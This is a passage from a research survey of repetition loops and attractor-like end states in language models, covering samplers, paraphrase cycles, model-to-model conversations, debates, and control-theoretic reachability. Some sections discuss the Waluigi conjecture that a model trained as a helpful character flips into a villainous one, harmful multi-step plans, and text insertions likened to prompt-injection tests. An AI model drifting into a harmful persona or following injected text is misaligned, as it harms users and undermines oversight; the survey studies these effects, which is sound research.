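In still larger models, the gaps may not level off so quickly. Chen and Wang pasted sentences into the context up to 200 times in eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The log-odds of continuing the repetition rose steeply at first, then kept rising slowly in most models. But these are medians over all positions in a sentence, whereas escape depends mainly on the weakest position, which Farid's smallest gap measures. The experiment does show that repeated text in the context is enough to strengthen a loop, even when the model didn't write the repetitions.

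### The window between repetition and incoherence

Raising the temperature prevents loops but eventually produces incoherent text. To measure the range of temperatures that avoids both problems, Farid sampled three 200-token continuations of each of the 40 prompts at twelve temperatures. A text counted as repetitive if it reused more four-token sequences than 95 per cent of comparable human passages did. It counted as incoherent if it was more surprising under a separate language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, than 90 per cent of human passages.

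In GPT-2, 68 per cent of texts ended in an exact loop at a temperature of 0.3, 27 per cent at 0.5, and none at 0.9 or above. Avoiding loose repetition took a higher temperature than avoiding exact loops. The combined share of looping and repetitive texts fell below half only at about 0.67, and the share of incoherent texts rose above half at about 0.88. The share of coherent texts peaked at 82 per cent at 0.8 and was below 25 per cent at both 0.6 and 0.9. Pythia-160M had a similar window between repetition and incoherence, but its share of coherent texts peaked at 71 per cent. For two GPT-2 prompts and five Pythia prompts, no tested temperature avoided both repetition and incoherence.

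The window was wider in larger models. In Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, more than half of the texts were coherent from 0.7 to 0.9, although the loops they entered were harder to leave. These tests measure repetition and surprise, so fluent nonsense could count as coherent.

### Three controllers

Farid used the escape analysis to design three controllers for GPT-2. The most direct one raises the sampling temperature when the text begins to loop. It calculates the lowest temperature that gives a 90 per cent chance of leaving the loop within one cycle, up to a maximum of 1.5, uses it for one cycle, and then returns to 0.3. Exact loops fell from 68 to 6 per cent of outputs, but the other 94 per cent were still repetitive, as the other 32 per cent had been without the controller. Raising the temperature therefore turned exact loops into looser repetition and produced practically no coherent text.

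Another controller deletes the loop from its first token onward, forbids that token at that position, and continues generating at the same temperature. At T = 0.5 this removed every exact loop, but 91 per cent of the outputs stayed repetitive.

Instead of fixing the temperature T, a feedback controller adjusts it after every token. It raises T when more than 2 per cent of the four-token sequences in the last 32 tokens repeat earlier ones, and lowers T when the recent text is too surprising. If half of the sequences are repeats and the surprise is normal, T rises by 0.024 per token, so it climbs from 0.4 to 0.8 in about 17 tokens. The controller settled near the middle of the temperature range that produces coherent text, but the share of its texts that were coherent varied between runs from 21 to 83 per cent. The best fixed temperature gave 82 per cent, so even the controller's best run beat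 it by only about one text in 120.

There is little room to improve on 82 per cent, because only 85 to 90 per cent of human text would pass. The scoring is set up so that 5 per cent of human passages count as repetitive and 10 per cent as incoherent. The feedback controller could still help find a good temperature without testing many, if its weaker runs can be improved.

Farid argues that the trap is stored in the context, while the controllers act on the sampling noise. Briefly raising the temperature may get the model past one token, but the repeated sentences remain in the context after the temperature drops, and they make further repetition likely. In terms of the escape law, this raises T for a few steps without lowering Δ for the steps that follow. Farid therefore suggests changing the model's state by editing its stored attention data or adding a steering vector.

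The rollback result fits this diagnosis less well. Rollback deletes the repeated copies, so if they alone kept the model looping, it should have continued normally. Some looser repetition may have remained in the earlier text, but GPT-2 also writes mostly repetitive text at T = 0.5 without any intervention. Deleting the loop and then continuing at T = 0.8 would help separate these explanations.

### When a sampler locks a loop

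Plain sampling always leaves some chance of escaping a loop, but a sampler that first discards unlikely tokens can remove that chance. If a loop token has a probability of 0.91, plain sampling leaves the loop at that step 9 per cent of the time. Under top-p sampling with p = 0.9, the loop token is the only one kept, so the sampler must choose it. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. If all positions stay locked in every later cycle, the loop can never end.

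Some software applies the temperature before it discards tokens, in which case a lower temperature makes locking easier. At T = 0.7, the probability needed for a lock falls from 0.9 to about 0.82.

Chen and Wang tested this on the sentences and other short texts they had pasted in repeatedly. At p = 0.9, 71 to 100 per cent of these texts, depending on the model, were locked throughout the last ten measured repetitions. None were locked under plain sampling.

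In practice, though, a very small chance of escaping a loop has almost the same effect as none. Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B for structured output such as tables and JSON, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. With the developers' recommended settings, 59 and 54 of 360 outputs, respectively, looped until the limit. Plain sampling at a temperature of 0.6 always leaves some chance of escape, but 53 and 40 outputs still did so.

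### Penalties that grow with the loop

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the scores of tokens that have already appeared. If the penalty has a fixed maximum, it only raises the probability at which a loop locks, so a strong enough loop still locks. With p = 0.9, a penalty of one point raises this threshold from 0.9 to 0.961, and a penalty of three points raises it to 0.9945. The penalty guarantees an exit only if it keeps growing until it exceeds the difference in score between the loop's tokens and tokens that haven't appeared yet.

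DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself"), a widely used sampler, is meant to prevent repetition loops by penalizing any token that would extend a sequence already in the text. The penalty grows exponentially with the length of the repeated sequence. With the default settings, it is about 2.5 points for a match of four tokens and 70 for a match of ten. To protect formatting, a match can't extend across a newline, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, so the penalty stops growing if a loop contains one of these every few tokens.

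Chen and Wang tested this weakness by inserting a colon at regular intervals into repeated sentences. With a colon after every six tokens, 61 per cent of the texts that had locked without DRY still locked with it, compared with 0.2 per cent with a colon after every eight. In free generation with six models, all 199 loops that persisted under DRY had at most seven tokens between these characters.

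Their solution is a penalty that grows exponentially with the number of times the same continuation has already followed the same 24 tokens. It counts across newlines and colons. They tested it on 1,800 structured outputs from five models, and measured mathematical accuracy in two of them:

| Sampler | Loops that reached the length limit | Accuracy on mathematics questions |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 319 | Baseline |
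| DRY | 150 | 2.5 to 14.2 points lower |
| DRY and count penalty | 0 | No lower than DRY |
| Count penalty alone | 1 | About the same as baseline |

This is good evidence that analysing a loop step by step can lead to better control, because Chen and Wang found the weakness by calculating how DRY's penalty changes along a loop. It also suggests that a controller works better when it responds to the repeated text itself. However, stopping loops doesn't guarantee useful output. With both penalties, the share of requested items that Qwen3-4B produced rose only from 34 to 38 per cent. The penalties also interfere with repetition that a user asks for. Success on such requests fell from above 90 per cent to about 10 per cent with DRY, with or without the count penalty. In a stricter copying test, the count penalty alone recovered about half of what DRY lost.

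### Reasoning models and early warnings

Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps, which gives them more chances to get stuck in a loop. Farid reports that Pipis and colleagues (2025) found loops in these models mostly at low temperature. They traced the loops to hard steps that the models had not learned properly and to errors that are correlated over time.

Farid tested Qwen3-0.6B on 18 school mathematics problems, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The model reached the right answer on 5 problems at T = 0.2, on 11 at 0.6, and on 4 at 1.0. It did best at the temperature its developers recommend, but with so few problems the difference between 5 and 11 could easily be chance. None of the runs ended in an exact loop. At T = 0.2 the model kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, and 13 of 18 runs hit the token limit. The escape law can't predict when such a run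 will move on, because it requires a fixed sequence of repeated tokens.

*Circular Reasoning* (2026) trains a detector on the hidden states of reasoning models to predict when they will start repeating statements. On average, the detector gives a warning more than 40 sentences, or about 1,500 tokens, before verbatim repetition begins. The paper's explanation is that the reasoning becomes circular in meaning before it repeats word for word. If so, a program that only compares the meanings of recent sentences might give a similar warning without access to the hidden states. Comparing the two at the same rate of false alarms would show how much the hidden states add.

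*Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (2026) combines detecting repetition with intervening to reduce it, mainly in models that process both images and text. The method compares what a layer adds to the residual stream during normal output with what it adds during attacker-provoked repetition. It then selects the coordinates that differ most and weakens them while the model runs. According to Farid, the paper shows that loops appear in the residual stream before they are visible in the text. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) examines a smaller intervention, on a single neuron.

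### Paraphrase cycles

A paraphrase cycle involves whole texts instead of single tokens. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The models were Mistral 7B, two Llama 3 models, three Qwen2.5 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The English texts were 1,000 sentences and 300 paragraphs, and four of the models also paraphrased 400 Chinese sentences.

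Each request contained only the instruction and the latest version of the text, so the text is the complete state. Unlike the context in ordinary generation, this state doesn't grow with every round. If the instruction stays the same and decoding is greedy, each text always leads to the same next text, so the process can have limit cycles in the strict sense.

Wang and colleagues measured periodicity by comparing each version with the one two rounds earlier. They calculated the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, and scaled it between 0 and 1. The periodicity score is 1 minus the average of these distances.

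*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) reports a simple example in which Qwen2.5-7B, with greedy decoding, alternated between "We begin with a prologue." and "We start with a prologue." Successive versions differ in 5 of 25 characters, a distance of 0.2, while versions two rounds apart are identical, so the score is 1. A model that returned the same sentence every time would also score 1, so Wang and colleagues also compared all pairs of rounds. They found that even-numbered versions resembled each other, as did odd-numbered ones.

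For English sentences, the scores included 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. The two-step pattern persisted when the researchers raised the temperature, until the text became nonsense. It also persisted when they chose randomly among four prompts or alternated between four models. Other changes, which they tested on paragraphs, weakened it:

| Change | Score before | Score after |
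|---|---|---|
| Prompt demanding more varied grammar and syntax | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Random insertions or deletions | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapping words | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The last three changes altered 5 per cent of the text after every round. An edit of that size can lower the score by a few points on its own, so the small effect of synonyms may not mean the cycle weakened.

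Wang and colleagues attribute the cycle to paraphrasing being reversible. A paraphrase must differ from its input, and the version before that input is already a good candidate. When they also showed the model that earlier version and required the output to differ from both, the cycle had three steps instead of two, which supports their explanation. They also found two-step patterns when a model repeatedly polished a text or translated it back and forth, although in translation the alternation between two languages is part of the task.

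Reversibility alone doesn't create an attractor. For example, the map that turns x into −x returns every number to its starting value after two steps, but none of its cycles attracts nearby numbers. The model's own probabilities give better evidence of attraction. Over the rounds, each new version became easier to predict from the previous one, and the alternatives the model generated became more alike. A more direct test would start from several human paraphrases of one sentence and check whether they all lead to the same pair.

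Wang and colleagues probably strengthened the cycles by keeping the most probable of ten candidate versions in every round, which removes much of the randomness even at a temperature of 0.6. Choosing a candidate at random instead reduced periodicity with little loss of meaning, while choosing the least probable one also reduced it but changed the meaning more.

Geng and colleagues confirm that repetition depends heavily on the decoding method. They ran 50 rounds with four models and counted only exact repeats of a sentence. Greedy decoding usually led to a fixed sentence or a short cycle within a few rounds. Ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.7 produced many more distinct sentences and delayed or prevented repeats. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote whole paragraphs in this way, it seldom repeated a full paragraph, but individual sentences often came back. A text can therefore repeat at one level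 but not at another, as when a conversation returns to the same topic in new words.

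## Recurring end states in conversations and agent loops

When two copies of a model talk to each other, they seldom repeat whole messages at first, but separate conversations can end on the same subject and in the same tone. People often call these end states attractors, but most of the evidence shows only that conversations reach them. A few experiments also disturb a running loop and track what happens, which comes closer to testing whether the loop has basins of attraction.

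### Conversations between copies of Claude

The best-known case comes from Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025). Anthropic connected two instances of Claude Opus 4, gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom", and analysed 200 conversations of 30 turns each. In 90 to 100 per cent of them, the discussion soon turned to consciousness or the models' own existence. Profuse mutual thanks followed, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji, or blank space to represent silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and wrote that it had not intentionally trained the model to do this.

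Some later accounts apply the highest figure to the whole progression. For example, *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* reports that about 100 per cent of conversations reach the state, but Anthropic's figure of 90 to 100 per cent covers only the early turn to philosophy. The word and emoji counts can also mislead. "Consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average, but the most common emoji appeared in only 65.5 per cent of them. A single transcript contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 uses of a spiral emoji, so its average of 15 uses per transcript does not describe a typical conversation.

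Two variations show that the end state depends on the set-up. When the instances could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns, typically before the spiritual stage. In automated audits, where Opus 4 had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13 per cent of conversations still reached the state within 50 turns, so very different starting points can lead to it.

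Anthropic repeated the experiment with several generations of Claude for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (2026), again using 200 conversations of 30 turns per model. This time it classified how the conversations ended:

| Model | Reported end state | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji | 32% |
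| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

The spiritual ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. Consciousness was the main topic in 72 per cent of Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

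These counts don't show whether a conversation would return to its end state after a disturbance, so the endings can only be called attractor-like. The emoji exchanges are probably ordinary repetition loops.

### Other companies' models

An informal comparison from February 2026 extended the procedure to models from other companies. Each model had five 30-turn conversations with a copy of itself, each with a different opening line, under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The researcher identified the end states by reading the transcripts. GPT-5.2 tended to design systems and protocols, Grok 4.1 Fast escalated into strings of grandiose invented words, and other conversations shrank to a few words about stillness. These patterns were roughly consistent across the openings, but five conversations per model are too few for reliable percentages.

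Changing the instructions had a limited effect on GPT-5.2. When the opening line asked it to talk about climbing, it began normally but later got stuck in an endless loop. When a system prompt forbade its usual engineering style, the conversation was ordinary at first, but a branching decision system had appeared by turn 22. If this happened in many runs, it would suggest that the model returns to its usual subject even when instructed otherwise.

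The comparison also included OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish checkpoints from different stages of training. Partway through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, all five conversations settled into a repeating pair of messages. After the next stage, which trains on preferences between answers, the conversations became more varied. Late in reinforcement learning, four of the five ended in calm, meditative phrases, but the final model had no single characteristic ending.

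### Debates within and between models

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) used a more structured task, in which two model instances debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one in support and one opposed. The two instances came from the same model in "self-play" and from different models in "mixed play". A sentence-embedding model turned each message into a vector of 384 numbers. Ko and Geiping then subtracted each topic's average vector, so that the remaining differences mostly reflected how a message was written and argued.

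In self-play, the messages of different models started close together in embedding space and moved towards separate regions. Ko and Geiping found the same pattern when they gave the instances no side to defend, when they repeated selected debates with three random seeds, and when they used another embedding.

Their measure of how well the end regions are separated is weaker evidence than it looks. For each model A, it divides the average squared distance between A's final messages and those of the nearest other model, B, by the average squared distance of A's messages from their own centre. The score exceeded 1 for all eight models, which they interpret as separation. But the score always equals

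S = 1 + (W_B + D²) / W_A

where W_A and W_B are the spreads of the two groups and D is the distance between their centres. It therefore exceeds 1 even if the centres coincide. Two identical groups would score 2, and four of the eight models scored between 1.5 and 1.84. Distances between the centres, which Ko and Geiping also report, are a better guide. It would also help to train a classifier to name the model from its last message and test it on new topics.

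The content of the messages is more convincing evidence of stable habits. A separate language model rated eight traits from 0 to 1, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.331 for commenting on the conversation itself, compared with 0.116 for Qwen 3.5. Haiku 4.5 showed the same tendency in a very different set-up, Anthropic's free conversations, where the conversation itself was its main subject in 50 per cent of cases.

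### How one model changes another

In mixed play, the two models' final messages were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than in self-play. The change ranged from a 68 per cent reduction in distance for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to a slight increase for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Models paired with Claude Haiku also commented on the conversation more than they did in self-play.

To see which model moved more, Ko and Geiping calculated a "partnerward pull":

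α = (m_A − s_A)·(s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

where s_A and s_B are the end points of models A and B in self-play, and m_A is A's end point when it debates B. A value of 0 means no movement towards the partner's self-play end point, and 1 means movement all the way. The average pull was 0.665 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.266 for Claude Haiku. Ko and Geiping conclude that nano is malleable and that Haiku resists influence while attracting others.

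Random variation can produce a positive pull without any influence, because s_A appears in both halves of the formula. If a self-play debate happens to end far from A's typical end point, almost any other debate will look like a move towards B. Suppose the typical end points of two models are 1 unit apart and every debate ends 1 unit from the typical point, each in an unrelated direction. With no influence, the pull would still be about 0.33, and the sideways movement would be about 0.75 of the distance between the self-play end points. In the real debates, the sideways movement was between 0.73 and 0.89 of that distance.

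The size of this bias depends on how much repeated debates on one topic differ. The researchers could measure the bias with the repeated self-play runs, by entering a second run into the formula as if it were a mixed debate. Without this control, a model whose debates vary a lot could appear malleable. The reduction in distance between the models avoids this problem because it is zero in the same example. It is therefore good evidence that the models influence each other, but the ranking of individual models is less certain.

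Messages can also have similar vectors but express different opinions. The models answered a questionnaire about the topic after every turn. Some moved towards neutral answers, but the two Grok instances kept opposite stances while their messages became similar. A debate partner also disturbs the model at every turn, like the constant input that removed one of the attractors in the one-unit network. To test for basins, a researcher could replace the partner for a few turns, bring back the original, and see where the debate ends.

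### The persona-attractor conjecture

Nardo (2023) made an older claim about conversational attractors in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, arguing that training a model to play a helpful character makes the opposite character easier to bring out. The effect is named after Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. The reference entry *Waluigi effect* gives the example of a purported transcript in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote a story in which it was bound by rules and wanted to break them.

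*Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* lists several reasons why a text predictor might behave this way. Stories often pair a protagonist with an antagonist. A rule against a subject, such as a forum banner forbidding it, suggests that the subject will come up. A trait such as kindness is hard to define, but once a text has defined it, its opposite is easy to find.

These reasons explain why an unwanted character might appear, but not why it would stay. Nardo also claimed that such characters "are attractor states of the LLM", arguing that a bad character can pretend to be good, whereas a good character has no reason to act badly. A single bad act therefore reveals the bad character, while good behaviour never rules it out, so the model should switch only from good characters to bad ones.

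This does not follow for an ideal predictor. Suppose a good character always writes the letter A, a bad one writes A or B with equal probability, and both are equally likely at the start. Each A doubles the odds in favour of the good character. After five As, the probability that the character is bad is 1 in 33, and after ten it is 1 in 1,025. The chance of seeing a B never exceeds 50 per cent, however long the text.

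The argument works better for a predictor with a short memory. If it can read only the last five letters, the chance of a B after five As stays at 1 in 66 however many As came before, so a B eventually appears, after 66 letters on average. But this switch isn't permanent either. The predictor then continues as the bad character, which writes A half the time, until five As in a row push the last B out of the window. This takes 62 letters on average. Both characters in this example are therefore metastable, and neither is an attractor. Researchers would have to measure whether a real model's bad character lasts longer than its good one.

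One proposal treats all possible texts as the state space and labels regions of it as safe or unsafe. Researchers would check whether models drift between these regions, whether they stay after crossing, and which inserted texts make them cross. The results could matter for plans with many steps. If a model carries out each harmful step 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step plan almost never succeeds, but if the first harmful step makes the rest nearly certain, the plan succeeds about 1 per cent of the time.

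Critics of this approach argue that dynamical-systems theory is most useful when a simple rule produces complicated behaviour, as with the weather. In a language model, the rule itself is complicated, and the conversations it produces may not be much more complicated. If so, studying the network's internal computation would explain more than studying its trajectories from outside. The objection is weaker when a model does much of its work over many steps of text, or when many models interact, because a single pass through the network then does less of the computation.

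Anthropic's audits provide weak evidence against the conjecture. Some of them gave Opus 4 harmful tasks, which should have favoured a villainous character, but the recurring end state was spiritual, and Anthropic reported no other comparable state. The evidence concerns only one model, and the audits were not designed to test the conjecture.

### Loops that contract or explore

A conversation with open-ended instructions has no fixed task, whereas in an agent loop, a program repeatedly applies the same instruction to a model's latest output. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) compares two such loops on the same model, one with an instruction to paraphrase the output and the other with an instruction to negate it.

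Tacheny converted each output into an embedding and adjusted the similarity scores to match human judgements. A stretch of the trajectory counted as a cluster if successive outputs were similar enough and all of it stayed close to its centre, allowing for a few outliers. Tacheny calls the centre of a cluster an attractor, and describes a loop as contractive if it ends up in one cluster, oscillatory if it alternates among several, and exploratory if no lasting cluster forms.

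The paraphrase loop was contractive, and the negation loop was exploratory. Under negation, the meaning kept wandering, although logic alone might suggest that it would alternate between a statement and its opposite. Neither loop was oscillatory. Repeated paraphrasing can produce cycles of two versions, but an embedding that mainly measures meaning may place both versions in the same cluster, which would hide the cycle.

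Under these definitions, a trajectory has to slow down or stay in one area, but it doesn't have to return after a disturbance. Tacheny acknowledges that the definitions describe only a finite number of steps and that the embedding is not the loop's true state. The paraphrasing instruction also tells the model to keep the meaning, so a model that follows it will stay close to the same meaning. The experiment shows that the end state depends on both the model and the instruction. Changing the instruction therefore gives some control, but someone with no knowledge of dynamical systems would also try that first.

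### Testing basins by inserting text

Kaplanski's preprint *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* is the most direct test of basins in text loops. Kaplanski ran 30-step loops on GPT-4o mini, inserted a passage at a chosen step, and recorded where the loop ended. In the main experiments, the loop appended each output to a growing transcript. The inserted passages fitted the conversation but led it in a different direction, and they ranged from 5 to 400 tokens, later up to 3,000.

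Kaplanski embedded the last 4,000 characters of the transcript and sorted the results into clusters with k-means. Each disturbed run had an undisturbed twin with the same starting prompt. The four measures give very different impressions of how easy the loops are to redirect:

| Measure | What it counts | Old text clipped | Full history kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw change | Runs that end in a different cluster from their twin | 50% at about 40 tokens, at most about 67% | – |
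| Net change | Raw change minus the rate for two undisturbed runs | At most about 32 points | – |
| Lasting departure | Runs that leave their cluster at the insertion and end outside it | About 36% at 400 tokens | About 50% at 400 tokens, 75–80% from 1,500 |
| Lasting arrival | Runs that leave and end in the cluster they first moved to | About 16% | 51% at 1,500 tokens |

About 35 per cent of undisturbed pairs ended in different clusters by chance (the stochastic floor). Inserting forty tokens, or about two sentences, raised the figure to 50 per cent, so the insertion added only 15 percentage points and chance accounts for the rest.

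The floor depends on the number of clusters. Two runs that end at random in one of five equally common clusters would differ 80 per cent of the time, and with two clusters they would differ 50 per cent. A floor of 35 per cent therefore means that the starting prompt still has a good deal of influence on the ending. A floor measured with one clustering also can't be subtracted from results obtained with another.

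### Why the memory rule matters

The last two columns differ because the model received different amounts of earlier text. In the clipped version, its input included only the latest 12,000 characters, or about 20 outputs of 600 characters, so the inserted passage had usually dropped out before the final measurement. In the full-history version, the passage stayed in the input at every later step.

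The clipped loops are a better test for basins, even though the unclipped loops gave the higher figure. A passage that stays in the context keeps influencing the output, and that may be the only reason the loop remains elsewhere. Once the passage is gone, a loop that remains elsewhere must be sustained by the text the model has written since.

The 36 per cent figure counts every disturbed run that left its cluster and ended outside it, but it does not measure the rate of basin crossings. Some undisturbed runs would also leave their clusters over the same number of steps, and subtracting their rate would give a net figure for lasting departure. A stricter test would also remove the inserted passage at a known step, then run the loop until everything written while the passage was visible had been replaced.

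In the full-history loops, lasting arrival fell from 51 per cent with insertions of 1,500 tokens to 32 per cent at 2,000, then rose to 41 per cent at 3,000. Kaplanski found that about half of this dip arose because the cluster recorded at the insertion step reflected the inserted text. When the loops ran for another 50 steps, 73 per cent of the dip disappeared, and the rest could have been chance. The dip is therefore weak evidence that very large insertions make the new state less stable.

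At these lengths, the rate of lasting departure also varied with the content of the inserted passage, from 54 to 58 per cent when it repeated the same text to 74 to 79 per cent when it combined several different texts. Making an insertion longer therefore does not always strengthen its effect in proportion.

### Overwriting the state

Some loops keep only the latest output. When Kaplanski replaced that output with the inserted text, nearly every loop changed cluster. The inserted text became the entire state, so the replacement itself moved the loop to a different state before the model ran. The result therefore doesn't show that the barriers between basins are low. In the one-unit network, this would be like setting the state to −0.957 by hand and counting the change as evidence that the boundary is easy to cross.

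In a second version, the model saw the passage for one step, but the program did not save it as the next state. Only 12 to 32 per cent of loops then changed cluster. The two methods differed by 60 to 80 percentage points in these loops, and by 14 to 34 points in loops that keep a transcript. The floor of 35 per cent comes from transcript loops, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the remaining change is due to chance.

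A security test that places hostile instructions in a web page or document measures something close to raw change if it checks only whether the model follows them immediately. The agent might recover a few steps later, or the instructions might stay in its memory and affect everything that follows. Kaplanski therefore recommends also reporting the floor and the lasting change, and treating the memory rule as part of a system's safety design. Most of the experiments used one small model, with some replication on GPT-4.1 nano, so the 40-token figure may not apply to other models.

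### Other explanations for the endings

A recurring ending in a free conversation could come from a small bias that adds up over the turns. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) suggests that training Claude to be friendly, compassionate and open-minded gave it a slightly hippie-like character, which repeated exchanges then amplify. The changes between Claude generations fit an explanation based on training, since Anthropic used the same procedure for every model in the later comparison, and the OLMo checkpoints fit it too. But training could produce either a steady drift or a true attractor, and these results don't distinguish between them. A small push in the opposite direction might, because a conversation with an attractor should return to the same ending, whereas one with a steady drift could remain behind by about the size of the push.

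Another possibility is that the model prefers the spiritual state and steers towards it. But when instances could end the conversation, they usually did so before reaching that state, which counts against this explanation. It also suggests that some endings occur because a conversation is forced to continue after the participants have run out of things to discuss. This would explain Mythos Preview's circular talk about being unable to finish and the repeated goodbyes in some OLMo conversations. Experiments that let either participant stop would show which endings still occur.

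Even vague opening instructions may also affect how a conversation ends. Phrases such as "Go wherever feels right" could favour personal or spiritual subjects. In Ko and Geiping's debates, where the instructions were very different, models could also have characteristic endings, but not the ones seen in free conversations. The instructions might therefore determine which of several characteristic endings a given model reaches.

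Agreeable partners could amplify whatever subject comes up first, even if they are different models. *Where does Sonnet 4.5's desire to "not get too comfortable" come from?* describes a conversation between Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 that kept escalating in the same ornate style. If agreement causes these end states, a partner that changes the subject or disagrees should delay them. Ko and Geiping's debates are only a partial test of this because some opponents softened their assigned positions as the debate went on.

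## Which outputs a prompt or intervention can reach

Inserting a passage into a running conversation can change how the conversation ends, but the experiments with such insertions mostly measured whether its direction changed. Steering also requires that the change produce the particular result the user wants. Engineers use control theory to determine whether and how they can drive a system to a chosen state.

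The reachable set from a starting state contains every state or output that some allowed input can produce. A system is controllable if it can get from any state to any other. Both depend on which inputs are allowed. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between optimising a model's input, editing its parameters and intervening on its activations. These methods don't reach the same states. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that adding a steering vector almost surely produces internal states that no prompt can reproduce exactly, although a prompt might come close enough to produce the same text.

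### Reaching a state and holding it

The two-coordinate system in which disturbances grow before they shrink makes a good example. Suppose an operator can add a number u to its second coordinate at every step:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 10y(t)

y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + u(t)

Two pushes move the state from (0, 0) to (10u(0), 0.5u(0) + u(1)). The operator can therefore reach any target (a, b) by choosing u(0) = a/10 and u(1) = b − a/20. For the target (3, −1), the pushes are 0.3 and −1.15.

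If the operator can push only the first coordinate, the second stays at zero, and (3, −1) is out of reach however strong the pushes are. In general, a linear system with two coordinates and one input is controllable if the push changes direction after one step, meaning that the old and new directions are not parallel. A push on the second coordinate, (0, 1), becomes (10, 0.5), so the system is controllable with that input. A push on the first, (1, 0), becomes (0.5, 0), which has the same direction, so the system is not controllable with that one.

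Limiting the size of the input also shrinks the reachable set. If no input can exceed 0.1 in size, the second coordinate stays between -0.2 and 0.2.

An operator who can steer the system to a state can't always keep it there. For example, one step after (3, −1), the first coordinate, x, is −8.5 whatever the operator does. The operator can hold the system only at states where x is 20 times y.

These pushes are open-loop control, in which the operator plans all inputs in advance. If a disturbance adds 0.1 to the second coordinate after the first push, the state ends at (4, −0.95). With feedback control, the operator measures the state at every step and could correct the error with two more pushes. Writing a single prompt is open-loop control, while reading each reply and asking for changes is feedback control.

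### Steering between meanings

Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, asked whether a user could drive a chatbot into any "state of mind". They treat the text in the model's context window as the state. Almost all possible token sequences are gibberish, so they consider only meaningful sentences, which they define as those that could be put together from pieces of text on the Internet. A meaning is a class of sentences that some classifier treats as equivalent, so "The shop is closed" and "The store isn't open" could count as the same state.

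They call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text makes the model produce it with a probability close to one. To find out when this is possible, they analysed a simplified conversation in which the user and the model take turns adding a token:

- **A necessary condition** for controlling the last ℓ tokens is that, with the latest ℓ − 2 tokens fixed, some choice of the earlier ones produces each possible next token.
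- **A sufficient condition** is that changing a single token, with all the others fixed, can produce each possible next token exactly once.

The sufficient condition is extremely hard to meet. For a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it requires that changing one word in a long text about Paris could make any of the 50,000 the next token. Many such changes probably leave the most likely next token the same.

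Soatto and colleagues' conclusion that chatbots are controllable therefore depends on a postulate that a well-trained model's map from meanings to meanings is effectively one-to-one and leaves no meaning out. This is close to assuming the conclusion, and they call the postulate the "most fragile element" of their analysis because testing it would take experiments on an unfeasible scale. Their definition of a well-trained model doesn't establish the postulate, since it requires only that all sufficiently probable outputs be meaningful. A model that always wrote the same sensible sentence would meet that definition. Their experiments tested whether language models can judge complete sentences, not whether prompts can reach a chosen meaning.

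### The prompt as a control input

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (*What's the Magic Word?*, 2023) avoid the problem of defining meaning by working with tokens. They put a prompt of at most k tokens before a fixed text, such as the beginning of a Wikipedia sentence. An output is reachable if some such prompt makes the model continue the text with that output under greedy decoding. The model is k-ε controllable on a set of texts and targets if at most a fraction ε of the targets are unreachable.

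They also proved a limit for a single attention layer. For each token of the fixed text, attention produces a weighted average of vectors. Take the average without a prompt and split it into a part along the desired output and a part perpendicular to it. To reach the desired output exactly, the prompt has to cancel the perpendicular part, Y⊥. This is impossible if

‖Y⊥‖ > kγ, where γ = e^α σ_v M_u / g

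Each prompt token contributes a vector of length at most σ_v M_u, where σ_v is the most the value matrix can stretch a vector and M_u is the length of the longest prompt vector. Before the weights are scaled to sum to one, each prompt token has weight at most e^α and the fixed text has total weight g. Here α = σ_q σ_k M_u M_x/√d, where σ_q and σ_k are the largest stretching factors of the query and key matrices, M_x is the length of the longest fixed-text vector, and d is the number of entries in a key vector. If the perpendicular part has length 5 and γ is 0.5, a prompt needs at least ten tokens to work.

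The bound rules out much less than it seems to. The perpendicular part can't be longer than σ_v M_x, and g can't exceed the number of fixed tokens times the largest weight they can have. So if prompt vectors can be as long as those of the fixed text, the bound never excludes any output for a prompt with at least as many tokens as the fixed text. The bound also leaves out the rest of the transformer, and an output it doesn't exclude may still be unreachable.

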